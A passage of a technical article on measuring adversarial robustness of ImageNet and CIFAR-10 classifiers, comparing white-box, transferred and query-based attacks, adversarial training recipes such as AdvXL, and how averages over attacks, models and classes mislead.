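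That zero needs some care because CW and EADEN look for the smallest change that fools the model, instead of staying within a fixed budget. Carlini and colleagues note that an attack with no limit on the change should always succeed eventually, so the size of the change is more informative than the success rate. The PGD column is better evidence because PGD had a fixed budget, apparently only a quarter of the standard 4/255, and still left no model with more than 1.20% accuracy.

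The averages are high because most of the 34 attacks are weak, or designed for a harder task than fooling one known model on one known picture. One attack changes a single pixel and leaves the supervised model with 73.27% accuracy. Sixteen are universal perturbations, which apply the same change to every image, whereas a white-box attacker would normally compute a separate change for each picture. Two of the five PGD attacks have an $\ell_\infty$ budget of only 0.25 and leave the supervised model with about 35% accuracy.

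The supervised model's score therefore depends mostly on the choice of attacks. It averages 37.99% over the 16 universal perturbations, 31.39% over the 18 attacks that treat each image separately, and 14.64% over the five versions of PGD.

On RobustBench, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 has 34.96% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, while an undefended ResNet-50 has 0.00%. The full average of 34.50% is almost identical to the first figure, so a reader who compared the two might wrongly conclude that adversarial training achieves nothing.

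Çağatan and colleagues were comparing training methods and didn't present any of these networks as a defence. They conclude that self-supervised models are generally more robust than the supervised one on ImageNet. Their averages only partly support this, since DINO, SwAV and SimCLR all score lower than the supervised model. Measured by the drop relative to clean accuracy, only SwAV does clearly worse. Some of the differences may be real for particular weak attacks, but under strong white-box attacks all eight models have almost no accuracy left to compare.

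### When another summary is appropriate

The per-image rate assumes that the attacker can try several attacks on a picture before submitting one. Goodfellow describes cases where this is unrealistic. An attacker may have too little time if they don't know the picture in advance, or may be unable to see whether an attempt succeeded. A service might also ban accounts that submit many suspicious pictures, although this doesn't stop a white-box attacker, who can test the attacks on a private copy of the model. If an attacker has to commit to the same attack for every picture, the success rate of the best single attack is the right measure.

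Models with random outputs need a different adjustment. Suppose a model randomly mislabels any version of a certain picture one time in ten. After 20 attempts, there is an 88% chance that at least one has succeeded, but that version would still fool the model only one time in ten if submitted again. Goodfellow suggests running the model several times on each version and choosing the one with the best average result. The evaluator should then test the chosen version with fresh random draws.

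A mean over attacks is legitimate when it estimates the expected loss from a known mix of attackers. If a share $w_j$ of attackers uses attack $j$, the expected success rate is

$$\sum_j w_j s_j$$

Here the weights come from evidence about attackers, such as the logs of a deployed system. The average can even include attacks with different norms if the weights reflect how often each attack occurs. An ordinary mean weights every attack equally, which is right only if all of them are equally common.

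In the ten-image example, suppose that 10% of attackers use A, 20% use B and 70% use C. The expected success rate is

$$0.1 \times 50\% + 0.2 \times 30\% + 0.7 \times 10\% = 18\%$$

An insurer or a website operator could reasonably plan around that 18% as long as the mix stays the same. The figure rises to 50% if the attackers find out that A works best, and to 80% if they start testing all three attacks on each picture.

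## Measured results for undefended and adversarially trained models

An undefended ImageNet classifier fails at attack budgets well below the standard one. Çağatan and colleagues report that PGD, with a budget that appears to be only 0.25/255, cuts a supervised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76% to about 35%. AutoAttack at 4/255 reduces such a network's accuracy to zero.

A change of a quarter of one brightness step makes the model misclassify more than half of the images it had classified correctly. An ordinary image file can't store a change that small because it records only whole steps.

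Some undefended models stay accurate at slightly larger attack budgets than others. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one behind SDM, tested 55 models, some undefended and some adversarially trained, in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*. For each image, they searched for the smallest budget at which an attack succeeds, then plotted accuracy against budget.

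Among the undefended models, plain vision transformers (ViTs) were the most resistant as the attack budget grew. Some undefended models with higher clean accuracy, including a Swin-B, lost accuracy faster than the ViTs. A ViT splits an image into patches and combines information across them, while a convolutional network such as ResNet slides small filters across the image.

These rankings depend on the budget. One earlier study found transformers more robust than convolutional networks and another found no difference. Liu and colleagues attribute this conflict to the studies' different budgets. They also warn that their own ranking of undefended models doesn't apply to adversarially trained ones, which are more robust.

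### More data without adversarial training

Larger training sets make ordinary classifiers more accurate, but the evidence that they improve robustness to white-box attacks is weak. Liu and colleagues compared models with and without extra training on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection of 14 million images. Under AutoAttack, the extra data made ViT more robust but Swin less robust.

On unattacked pictures, the same data raised a large ViT's average score from 35.4% to 57.4% across ten test sets, which include sketches, blurred photographs and odd viewpoints. Handling unusual pictures is evidently a different ability from withstanding an attack.

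Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, seem at first to give a more encouraging answer. They tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, and found that the average attack success rate falls by about 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in data. Their fitted line is

$$\text{success rate (\%)} = 55.53 - 3.16\,\log_{10}(\text{number of training images})$$

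That gives about 36% at the small end and 23% at the large end. Some of the fall must be due to model size, because the models trained on more data also tended to be larger. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a fall of 13.4 points.

None of the attacks in the study were white-box. The attacker sees no gradients and can change the image by any amount. The attacks fall into six groups: random perturbations, two kinds of geometric mask over the image, pasted objects, common corruptions such as blur, and changes of artistic style.

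The best model in the study, DINOv2-G, had an average attack success rate of 10.3%, while an adversarially trained Swin-L has a rate of 24.5% under AutoAttack. These numbers do not show that DINOv2-G is more robust, because a model can ignore a striped mask and still fail under PGD.

Neither study ran AutoAttack at 4/255 on an undefended model trained on a billion images. Such a model might keep some accuracy, but these results give little reason to expect much. Data on that scale does help a great deal when combined with adversarial training.

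### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the loss $L$ small on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that make it small on the worst allowed version of each image:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which is to find the perturbation $\delta$ that does the most damage to image $x$ with label $y$. The outer minimum is the defender's. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so a few steps of PGD stand in for it. One training step then goes like this:

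1. Take a batch of training images and their correct labels.
2. Attack each image with PGD, using the network's current weights.
3. Run the attacked images through the network and compute the loss against the original labels.
4. Work out how the loss changes with each weight, and adjust the weights slightly to lower it.
5. Throw the attacked images away.

Adversarial training needs new attacks after each weight update because a perturbation that fooled the old weights may not fool the new ones.

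An ordinary training step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network. Adversarial training adds another of each for every PGD step, so with $k$ attack steps it takes about $k+1$ times as much computation. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, use the same arithmetic when they equate 50 epochs with two-step attacks to 75 epochs with one-step attacks, since both require 150 forward and backward passes over the data. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* cites a range of 3 to 30 times the computation of ordinary training.

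Adversarial training uses much weaker attacks than evaluation does. Liu and colleagues trained with three steps of $2\epsilon/3$ each, just enough to move a pixel value from one end of its allowed range to the other. Adding steps improves robust accuracy surprisingly little. Singh and colleagues' small ConvNeXt reached 46.4% robust accuracy with one-step training and 47.5% with two-step training. A third step added 0.7 points in a longer run, and only 0.14 points for a larger model.

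### Scores from 2019 to 2024

Early adversarial training on ImageNet used shortcuts to save computation. *EasyRobust* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 for two ResNet-50 models trained this way. The 2019 model, whose training reused gradients, has 28.58% accuracy, and the 2020 model, trained with single-step attacks, has 26.24%. Another ResNet-50 from 2020, trained with a multi-step attack, reaches 34.96%.

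In 2022, the transformer variant XCiT-L reached 47.60% and a ViT-B reached 53.50%. The Swin-L that Liu and colleagues trained in 2023 reached 59.56%. In 2024, a very large ViT trained with the AdvXL method reached 71.0%.

All of these results come from AutoAttack, which was released in 2020. The papers that introduced the oldest models came earlier, so their published scores are from other attacks and aren't directly comparable with these.

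Weaker attacks can also hide differences between models. Liu and colleagues used 1,000 images to compare two adversarially trained ResNet-152 networks, their own and a 2019 model with added layers meant to remove noise from its internal features.

| Attack at 4/255 | ResNet-152 from 2019 | ResNet-152 from 2023 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 51.6% | 54.6% | 3.0 points |
| PGD, 100 steps | 48.8% | 49.6% | 0.8 points |
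| AutoAttack | 41.0% | 46.7% | 5.7 points |

Under PGD the two look equally good. AutoAttack finds many more errors in the older one. (Its training used a budget of 16/255, so this isn't a pure comparison of methods.)

In the same results, XCiT-L keeps 55.7% accuracy under the single-step attack and 57.1% under 100-step PGD, even though 100 steps should do at least as much damage as one. Either the PGD attack got stuck or the 57.1% is a mistake, so AutoAttack's 49.6% is the figure to use.

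### Robust accuracy, success rate and total error

The table applies the measures from earlier to the best-known models. All the results are for AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Success rate | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, undefended | 76.5% | 0.0% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 64.0% | 35.0% | 45.4% | 65.0% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.0% | 58.5% | 25.0% | 41.5% |
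| Swin-L | 78.9% | 59.6% | 24.5% | 40.4% |
| MeanSparse Swin-L | 78.80% | 62.12% | 21.2% | 37.9% |
| AdvXL ViT-g | 83.9% | 71.0% | 15.4% | 29.0% |

The MeanSparse row needs a correction because the model's lower re-tested score of 58.92% is slightly behind that of the unmodified Swin-L. The label "ResNet-50" also refers to more than one model. Singh and colleagues list an adversarially trained version with 65.88% clean and 33.18% robust accuracy.

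Adversarial training clearly works. It raises a ResNet-50's accuracy under attack from 0% to 35%, and the best model here reaches 71%. But that model still misclassifies 29% of attacked images, and a reader who sees only the 15.4% attack success rate could easily think the error rate was about half that.

More than half of the ViT-g's total error (16.1 of 29 points) comes from images it mislabels without any attack. Its 11.4-point lead over the Swin-L also comes partly from better ordinary classification. If the attack had destroyed the same share of correct answers in both models, the ViT-g would have had about 63.3% accuracy under attack, roughly 4 points above the Swin-L. The other 7 or 8 points of the lead come from the ViT-g keeping a larger share of its correct answers.

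RobustBench doesn't list the AdvXL models. The 30 ImageNet models on it that Bunzel examined in July 2026 date from 2019 to 2024, and none has a clean accuracy above 81.48%. Anyone relying on the leaderboard alone would therefore underestimate the state of the art by about nine points, or eleven after the MeanSparse correction. The 30 models have a mean robust accuracy of 46.69%, much lower than the top entry's, so a typical entry misclassifies more than half of the attacked images.

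### What raised the scores

The obvious difference between the 2020 and 2023 models is the architecture. Liu and colleagues trained three networks of nearly the same size and found 49.7% robust accuracy for ViT-B, 56.8% for ConvNeXt-B and 57.3% for Swin-B. Swin is a transformer whose patches exchange information mainly within local windows, and ConvNeXt is a convolutional network with a similar modern layout. (These scores come from the slightly easy sample of 1,000 images that Reznik and colleagues also use, on which Swin-L gets 62.3% instead of 59.6%.)

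The larger models are also more robust. On the same images, robust accuracy rises from 55.6% for the small Swin to 62.3% for the large one, and from 54.3% to 60.1% for ConvNeXt.

The newer architectures' gain over ResNets is harder to determine. Reznik and colleagues point out that the ResNet-101 had a shorter and simpler training schedule than the ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L. Its 42.2% therefore reflects weaker training as well as an older design.

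The training recipe can greatly affect the robust accuracy of a single architecture, as two versions of Swin-B show. The one that Mao and colleagues trained has 75.05% clean and 47.42% robust accuracy, while the one that Liu and colleagues trained has 76.16% and 56.16%. The second model's robust accuracy is almost nine points higher, though its clean accuracy is only about one point higher. Mao and colleagues had weakened the data augmentation (random alterations to the training pictures) because they worried about restricting the model too much, which may explain part of the gap.

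Singh and colleagues measured the effect of each part of a good recipe by adding the parts one at a time. The table gives robust accuracy for two small networks after each addition.

| Training | ConvNeXt-T | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Random initial weights, simple augmentation, 50 passes | 37.6% | 34.4% |
| Start from a trained undefended model | 42.2% | 44.3% |
| Add heavy augmentation | 47.5% | 44.0% |
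| Train for 300 passes instead of 50 | 49.5% | 48.1% |

Together, the three changes added 12 points for one network and 14 for the other, without extra images. Clean accuracy also rose, by 8.5 and 9.7 points. The order matters, because heavy augmentation made training fail when a ConvNeXt started from random weights. Starting from an undefended model makes the first stage of adversarial training much easier because the model already recognises the objects, even though it isn't robust.

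Liu and colleagues got a similar result with a small Swin. Mixup, which blends two training pictures and their labels, raised robust accuracy by 5.2 points, more than all their other adjustments combined. They think it helps because adversarial training easily overfits, meaning the network learns to resist attacks on its training images but not on new ones.

The two teams seem to disagree about whether it helps to start from an already trained model. Singh and colleagues found large gains, while Liu and colleagues got 57.4% for a Swin-B that started from ImageNet-21K weights and 57.3% for one trained from scratch. Training time probably explains the difference, since Singh and colleagues measured their gains over 50 passes and Liu and colleagues found that starting from trained weights mainly made training faster. The starting model also has to suit the task. A ViT-B that started from the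 image half of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, ended up almost seven points worse than one trained from scratch.

### The convolutional stem and image resolution

Both networks in the ablation table also have a convolutional stem, which shrinks the image gradually through layers of small overlapping filters. The ViT has four such layers and the small ConvNeXt has two. A standard ViT instead cuts the image into separate blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each block into a list of features in a single step. A standard ConvNeXt does the same with blocks of 4 by 4 pixels.

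With the full recipe, the stem raised ViT-S from 44.0% to 48.1% and ConvNeXt-T from 48.6% to 49.5%. The benefit disappears for larger ConvNeXts. ConvNeXt-B scored 54.34% without the stem and 54.38% with it, a difference of two images in 5,000. The stem's main effect is on attacks not used in training.

Singh and colleagues also found that their models did better on pictures slightly larger than the training images. Testing ConvNeXt-B at 256 by 256 pixels instead of 224 by 224 raised robust accuracy from 56.1% to 57.3%, even though the attacker can then change 196,608 values instead of 150,528. Clean accuracy also rose by a point, which apparently made up for the stronger attack. At a budget of 8/255, the stronger attack matters more, and going up to 320 pixels lowers robust accuracy from 30.4% to 27.9%.

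Increasing the image resolution can add one or two points, as much as many of the gaps between leading models, so a fair comparison has to include the image size. A ConvNeXt-L with a convolutional stem scores 57.7% at 224 pixels and 59.4% at 320, which nearly matches Swin-L.

### Adversarial training on a billion images

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* presents a training method called AdvXL. Its largest model, ViT-g, has about a billion parameters, roughly five times as many as Swin-L. ViT-g was trained mainly on DataComp-1B, a dataset of about 1.3 billion captioned web images.

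Web images have no ImageNet labels, so AdvXL trains on their captions instead. A frozen text network turns each caption into a list of numbers, and the image network learns to produce a similar list for the matching image. The attack perturbs the image to make the two lists less similar, and the training step updates the image network to make them similar again.

To make this affordable, AdvXL splits training into two stages:

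1. A long first stage uses small pictures and weak attacks. For the largest models it ran through 5.12 billion pictures, or about four passes over the collection, at only 84 by 84 pixels.
2. A short second stage uses full-size pictures and three-step attacks. It covered 38.4 million pictures at 224 by 224 pixels, then another 6.4 million at 336 by 336.

Tests on a ViT-B show why both stages are necessary. Training on full-size images throughout gave 54.5% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Shrinking the first-stage images to 112 by 112 cut the computation by three quarters and lowered accuracy by two points. Also omitting the second stage reduced accuracy to 39.3%. One-step attacks in the first stage worked as well as three-step ones, with half the computation.

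The next table shows how scores changed as the model, the data and the length of training grew. They are for 20-step PGD, so they are not comparable with the AutoAttack results above. Computation is relative to the first row.

| Model | Data added to ImageNet | Pictures in first stage | Computation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | none | 256 million | 1 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
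| ViT-L | none | 256 million | 3.4 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H | none | 256 million | 11.4 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 3.4 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 6.8 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 16.2 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 17.6 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 77.2 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

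On ImageNet alone, a bigger model soon stops helping. ViT-H scored only 0.2 points higher than ViT-L and needed more than three times the computation. With ImageNet-21K added and longer training, ViT-H scored 2.2 points higher. More varied data helped even when the model saw the same number of images, raising ViT-L from 54.7% to 56.1%.

The biggest improvements are harder to explain. The DataComp-1B row is six points higher than the LAION-400M row, but the model, the data and the length of training all changed at once. The table shows that scaling all three together works, but not how much each contributed.

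The ranking of architectures also reversed at larger scale. With the AdvXL recipe on ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B beat ViT-B by 54.2% to 52.5%. On LAION-400M, ViT-L beat ConvNeXt-L by 62.2% to 58.5%. The newer designs' advantage in 2023 may therefore have been specific to training on a million images.

Part of AdvXL's lead comes from the final training at 336 pixels. ViT-H scored 68.2% under PGD before this step and 69.8% under AutoAttack after it. AutoAttack is normally the harder test, so the step probably added at least 1.6 points.

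ViT-g took about 12 times the training computation of the previous record holder, a Swin-L. Training on the same number of pictures without the two-stage shortcut would have taken about 250 times as much. ViT-H is arguably better value, since it needed 38% less computation than ViT-g and scored only 1.2 points lower. Few organisations can afford to train either, but anyone who can obtain the trained weights can skip the training.

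### Larger budgets

All these models except the 2019 ResNet-152 were trained against changes of at most 4/255, but an attacker may make larger ones. Singh and colleagues ran AutoAttack at several perturbation budgets on a ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem and 75.9% clean accuracy.

| Budget | Robust accuracy | Success rate | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 66.9% | 11.9% | 33.1% |
| 4/255 | 56.1% | 26.1% | 43.9% |
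| 6/255 | 43.8% | 42.3% | 56.2% |
| 8/255 | 30.4% | 59.9% | 69.6% |

Accuracy falls steadily as the perturbation grows, with no sudden collapse just beyond the training budget. Each additional 2/255 lowers accuracy slightly more than the last.

A defender who expects larger changes to the image can train for them. Singh and colleagues trained the same ConvNeXt-B for another 25 epochs at 8/255. This raised its robust accuracy at that budget by 2.8 points, from 30.4% to 33.2%, but lowered its clean accuracy by 4.2 points, from 75.9% to 71.7%.

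A good recipe can matter more than the right training budget. A ConvNeXt-B trained only at 4/255 beat an XCiT-L trained at 8/255, by 30.4% to 28.7%.

Training for a large budget can also reduce robustness at a smaller one. The 2019 ResNet-152 trained at 16/255 did worse at 4/255 than the ResNet-152 trained at 4/255, as the earlier table shows, but Liu and colleagues found that the model trained at 16/255 did better at 8/255.

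### Other norms

With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the $\ell_2$ test allows a perturbation with a Euclidean length of up to 2. The $\ell_1$ test limits the sum of the absolute changes to 75, which is enough to turn 75 of the image's 150,528 values from fully dark to fully bright.

If the attacker spread these budgets evenly over the image, each value would move by only 1.3/255 in the $\ell_2$ test and 0.13/255 in the $\ell_1$ test, well within the $\ell_\infty$ limit. The danger is that the attacker can concentrate the change in a few places, and a model trained only against $\ell_\infty$ attacks has not been trained on such changes.

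| Model | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | $\ell_2$, 2 | $\ell_1$, 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 33.2% | 18.9% | 3.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B with stem | 56.3% | 49.4% | 23.6% |
| ViT-B with stem | 54.7% | 56.3% | 32.1% |
| ConvNeXt-L with stem, at 320 pixels | 59.4% | 56.2% | 33.8% |
| AdvXL ViT-g | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

None of these models was trained against $\ell_2$ or $\ell_1$ attacks. The ResNet-50 has almost no protection against the $\ell_1$ attack, and even the ViT-g misclassifies more than half of the images.

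The convolutional stem raised ViT-S from 37.5% to 50.4% in the $\ell_2$ test and from 15.1% to 26.7% in the $\ell_1$ test. It also improved ConvNeXt-T by about ten points in each. Singh and colleagues say they don't know why.

Image size affects the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ scores much more than the $\ell_\infty$ ones. A larger image has more values, so a fixed $\ell_2$ or $\ell_1$ budget allows less change per value. Testing the ConvNeXt-L at 320 pixels instead of 224 raised its $\ell_2$ score from 47.0% to 56.2% and its $\ell_1$ score from 22.2% to 33.8%. When Singh and colleagues increased the $\ell_2$ budget in proportion to the resolution, the gain from larger images became marginal.

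The ViT-g finished training at 336 pixels and was presumably attacked at that size too. Its lead over models tested at 224 pixels is therefore partly due to an easier test. The ConvNeXt-L at 320 pixels is a fairer comparison, and the ViT-g still beats it by 14.2 points in the $\ell_2$ test and 12.9 in the $\ell_1$ test.

If an attacker could choose any of the three norms for each picture, the ViT-g's accuracy would be at most 46.7%, and probably lower, because some pictures it classifies correctly under the $\ell_1$ attack will be misclassified under one of the others. Defenders can train against several norms at once, but Singh and colleagues note that this gives worse results on each norm than training for that norm alone.

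## What averages over attack settings, models and classes conceal

Fenaux and colleagues found that nine transferred attacks raised the average error rate of 17 defended ImageNet models by only 1.70 percentage points. On a largely overlapping set of models, white-box AutoAttack raises the average error rate by about 25 points at the same perturbation budget. Both averages are correct, but a reader who takes the first as a general measure of the defences will greatly overestimate how well they work.

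### Nine transferred attacks

Fenaux and colleagues ran every attack at 4/255 on the 5,000 images that RobustBench uses. They targeted 68 undefended models from the PyTorch library and 17 defended ones from RobustBench. Some surrogate models were undefended. The other three were the worst, median and best defended models in the collection, ranked by accuracy under white-box AutoAttack.

The paper defines its main measure, "accuracy degradation", as one minus the accuracy under attack. This is the total error, so it includes images that the models get wrong without any attack. The tables give the error added by the attack in parentheses after each total, but the text sometimes calls this smaller number "degradation" too, so a quoted figure could be either.

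The next table gives both, averaged over the nine attacks and all the targets of each kind.

| Surrogate | Undefended targets, total error | Added by attack | Defended targets, total error | Added by attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 24.22% | – | 28.34% | – |
| Undefended | 57.43% | 33.21 points | 30.04% | 1.70 points |
| Worst defended | 29.58% | 5.36 points | 31.75% | 3.41 points |
| Median defended | 32.38% | 8.16 points | 32.56% | 4.22 points |
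| Best defended | 31.97% | 7.75 points | 32.72% | 4.38 points |

The defences work very well against attacks made with undefended surrogates, cutting the average error from 57% to 30%, and nearly all of that 30% was there before the attack. Attacks made with defended surrogates add more than twice as much error to defended targets as those made with undefended surrogates, though the total is still only about 33%.

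In the last row, which uses the best defended surrogate, the attacks add less error to the defended targets, but those targets still have the higher total error because they make more mistakes on unaltered images.

### Weak attacks in the mean

The mean of 4.38 points covers attacks of very different strength. This table shows how much error each one adds to the defended targets:

| Attack | Undefended surrogate | Best defended surrogate |
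|---|---|---|
| Admix | 2.15 points | 8.15 points |
| VNI-FGSM | 1.67 points | 7.71 points |
| OPS | 3.67 points | 7.12 points |
| PGN | 1.88 points | 6.99 points |
| AutoAttack | 0.92 points | 4.88 points |
| LGV | 1.94 points | 4.13 points |
| CDTP | 0.70 points | 0.72 points |
| BIA | 0.95 points | −0.10 points |
| SSAH | 1.46 points | −0.17 points |

With the best defended surrogate, BIA and SSAH made the targets slightly more accurate. Excluding these two attacks raises the mean accuracy loss from 4.38 to 5.67 points, and the four strongest attacks average 7.49. Even the 8.15 points for Admix underestimates the loss an attacker could cause by using a different attack on each model or image.

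One strong attack can also raise a mean. LGV trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate before attacking it, and Fenaux and colleagues think this further training may undo the surrogate's defence. With the best defended surrogate, LGV added 31.93 points of error to the undefended targets, while no other attack added more than 9.78. Without LGV, the mean across attacks would be 4.73 points instead of 7.75.

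Earlier benchmarks of transferred attacks used only undefended surrogates, and Fenaux and colleagues argue that this greatly understated the danger to defended models. They estimate that an attacker who can also choose a defended surrogate adds 2.15 times as much error as one limited to undefended surrogates. This raises total error from 32.0% to about 36.2%, a relative increase of roughly an eighth. The 2.15 ratio is the right one for comparing attacks, but total error matters more to someone using the model.

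They argue for studying transferred attacks because an outsider can use them even when a company guards its model's weights and limits queries. The attacker needs only similar training data, which is often public, and contacts the target just once, to submit the finished image. The model itself therefore has to resist the attack.

A company that keeps its weights secret has good reason to look at the results of transferred attacks, but not to average them over nine attacks, because an outsider would pick the strongest one. The company should plan for an error rate of at least 36.49%, which Admix achieves on average against the defended models.

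### The same defences under white-box attack

Bunzel reports that the mean accuracy of 30 ImageNet entries on RobustBench falls from 73.12% on unaltered images to 46.69% under white-box AutoAttack, a loss of 26.43 points.

One of the 30 models is almost certainly RobustBench's undefended ResNet-50, whose accuracy falls to zero under attack. The mean clean accuracy in RobustBench's table is 73.12% with that model and 73.01% without it. Without it, the average accuracy of Bunzel's 29 defended models falls from about 73.0% to 48.3% under attack, a loss of 24.7 points. That is three times the loss the strongest transferred attack caused in the defended targets, and more than 14 times the 1.70-point average.

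The two collections differ. Fenaux and colleagues started with 21 defended ImageNet models, used three as surrogates and dropped one because it didn't work with every attack. Bunzel's list is longer, and its defended models are about 1.3 points more accurate on unaltered images.

These differences cannot explain the contrast. The 29 defended models listed by Croce and colleagues lose between 18.9 and 36.4 points of accuracy under white-box attack, so any 17 of them would lose at least 18.9 points on average.

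The cleanest comparison uses only AutoAttack, because both studies include it. It lowers the average defended model's accuracy by 0.92 points when the attacker computes it on undefended surrogates, 4.88 points when computed on the best defended surrogate, and about 24.7 points when computed on the target itself. AutoAttack wasn't designed to transfer between models, which is probably why four of the other attacks are more effective than it when computed on the best defended surrogate.

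A query-based attack also does much less damage than a white-box one. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022) reports accuracy at 4/255 on 10,000 images under white-box PGD and under Square Attack, which sees only the model's outputs:

| Model | No attack | Square Attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, undefended | 76.13% | 11.48% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-50, 2019 | 62.41% | 54.93% | 35.47% |
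| ResNet-50, 2020, multi-step training | 63.87% | 56.58% | 42.23% |
| WideResNet-50-2, 2020 | 68.41% | 61.29% | 44.75% |

Square Attack is enough to show that the undefended model is vulnerable. It lowers the accuracy of each defended model by only about seven points, roughly as much as the best transferred attacks do.

The 2020 ResNet-50 leads the 2019 one by 6.8 points under PGD but only 1.7 under Square Attack, so averaging results over the two attacks would show a smaller lead than PGD alone.

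Even two white-box attacks can rank models differently. In results from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, a WideResNet-50-2 from 2024 is more accurate than a small XCiT under PGD (48.4% to 46.0%) but less accurate under AutoAttack (42.4% to 43.1%). The AutoAttack gap is only seven images in 1,000, but the XCiT also leads on RobustBench's larger sample, by 41.78% to 40.60%.

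### A mean over models

Bunzel's mean of 46.69% suggests that a typical defended model misclassifies more than half of the attacked images. In fact, the median in RobustBench's table is 51.56%, so a typical defended model gets slightly more than half of them right. The 29 robust accuracies range from 25.32% to 59.68%:

| Robust accuracy | Number of defended models |
|---|---|
| 50 to 60% | 15 |
| 40 to 50% | 7 |
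| 30 to 40% | 4 |
| 25 to 30% | 3 |

The mean for the 29 models is 48.1%, slightly below the figure from Bunzel's data because RobustBench's table uses the lower re-tested scores for MeanSparse. Only four models are within two points of this mean. Five weak models from 2019 and 2020 pull it down, averaging 30.8%, while the other 24 average 51.7%.

The mean also depends on how many models each research team submitted. Six of the 29 models come from one study, which tested convolutional stems, and both MeanSparse models are modified versions of other entries. The leaderboard average is therefore a poor guide to what a new defence will achieve, and a worse guide to what the best defence can do.

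Clean accuracy does not reliably indicate which models withstand attacks best. A Swin-B from 2022 has 74.66% clean accuracy, slightly more than the 74.10% of a small ConvNeXt with a convolutional stem. Under attack, the Swin-B's accuracy falls to 38.30% and the ConvNeXt's to 52.42%, a difference of 706 images in 5,000.

The transferred results of Fenaux and colleagues are also averages over models, and they used them to ask whether a company should reveal that it defends its classifier. In their game, the defender chooses between an undefended and a defended model, and the attacker chooses between an undefended and a defended surrogate. With the VNI-FGSM attack and the median defended surrogate, the total error is:

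| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended surrogate | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the defender announces a defended model, the attacker picks a defended surrogate and the error is 36.41%. A secretive defender can do slightly better by choosing at random and using an undefended model 21.53% of the time. Both surrogates then give the attacker the same result:

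$$0.2153 \times 58.16 + 0.7847 \times 30.01 \approx 0.2153 \times 34.84 + 0.7847 \times 36.41 \approx 36.07$$

Secrecy helps the defender by 0.34 percentage points here, and by only 0.18 when the attacker can choose among all nine attacks. Fenaux and colleagues take this as evidence that transparency can harm security. The effect follows from their table, but it is tiny and depends on the averages.

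A real defender wouldn't pick a defended model at random from the 17. If the chosen model's error in the bottom right cell were below 34.84%, instead of 36.41%, it would be the better choice against either surrogate, and the defender would gain nothing from secrecy. This seems quite achievable, because the best of the defended models make about seven fewer errors per 100 unaltered images than the average one. But the defender could also choose a better undefended model, and the averages can't show which would then be the better choice.

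### Differences between classes

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) warns that a good average can give a false sense of robustness. Its example is a self-driving car whose classifier is robust on average but easily fooled when classifying people. The study also found that adversarial training widens the differences between classes.

Standard ImageNet scores give almost no information about robustness in individual classes, because the test sets have too few images of each class. RobustBench's 5,000 images include only about five per class, and the full validation set has 50. Even then, the margin of sampling error for a class near 50% accuracy is 14 points either way.

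Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, plotted the robust accuracy of 12 randomly chosen ImageNet classes during a model's adversarial training. The gap between the best and worst class eventually reached 80 percentage points. Even if all 12 were equally robust, sampling 50 images from each would typically produce a gap of 20 to 25 points by chance, so most of the difference is real. The training used a fast method that gives a fairly weak defence, and a stronger model might have a smaller gap.

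CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images for each of its ten classes, which makes comparisons between classes much more precise. Tian and colleagues tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model with several attacks:

| Attack | All classes | Cat | Automobile | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transferred | 80.2% | 68.3% | 87.7% | 19.4 points |
| Single step | 65.5% | 41.5% | 81.2% | 39.7 points |
| PGD | 52.1% | 25.3% | 71.6% | 46.3 points |

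Under PGD, the model misclassifies three quarters of the cats, although its average accuracy is above 50%. Most of this weakness and most of the overall accuracy loss do not appear under the transferred attack.

Tian and colleagues found that stronger attacks further reduce accuracy mainly on classes that are already vulnerable. They designed a version of PGD that rescales the model's confidence in each class before computing gradients. Against one CIFAR-10 defence, it lowered average accuracy from 60.7% to 50.4%. Accuracy on deer fell from 47.9% to 23.0%, while accuracy on horses fell only from 70.5% to 66.9%. Per-class results from a weak attack may therefore be misleading even when the average accuracy is only moderately too high.

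Most of the errors were between similar classes, such as cats and dogs, or different dog breeds in ImageNet. Models also tend to be weak on the same classes, so switching to another defended model may not help much. This suggests that the images themselves are a large part of the cause of these weaknesses.

Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, compared all 1,000 ImageNet classes for five defended models, without running any attack. Their score for a picture depends on how far the probability of the correct label $p_y$ exceeds that of the strongest wrong label:

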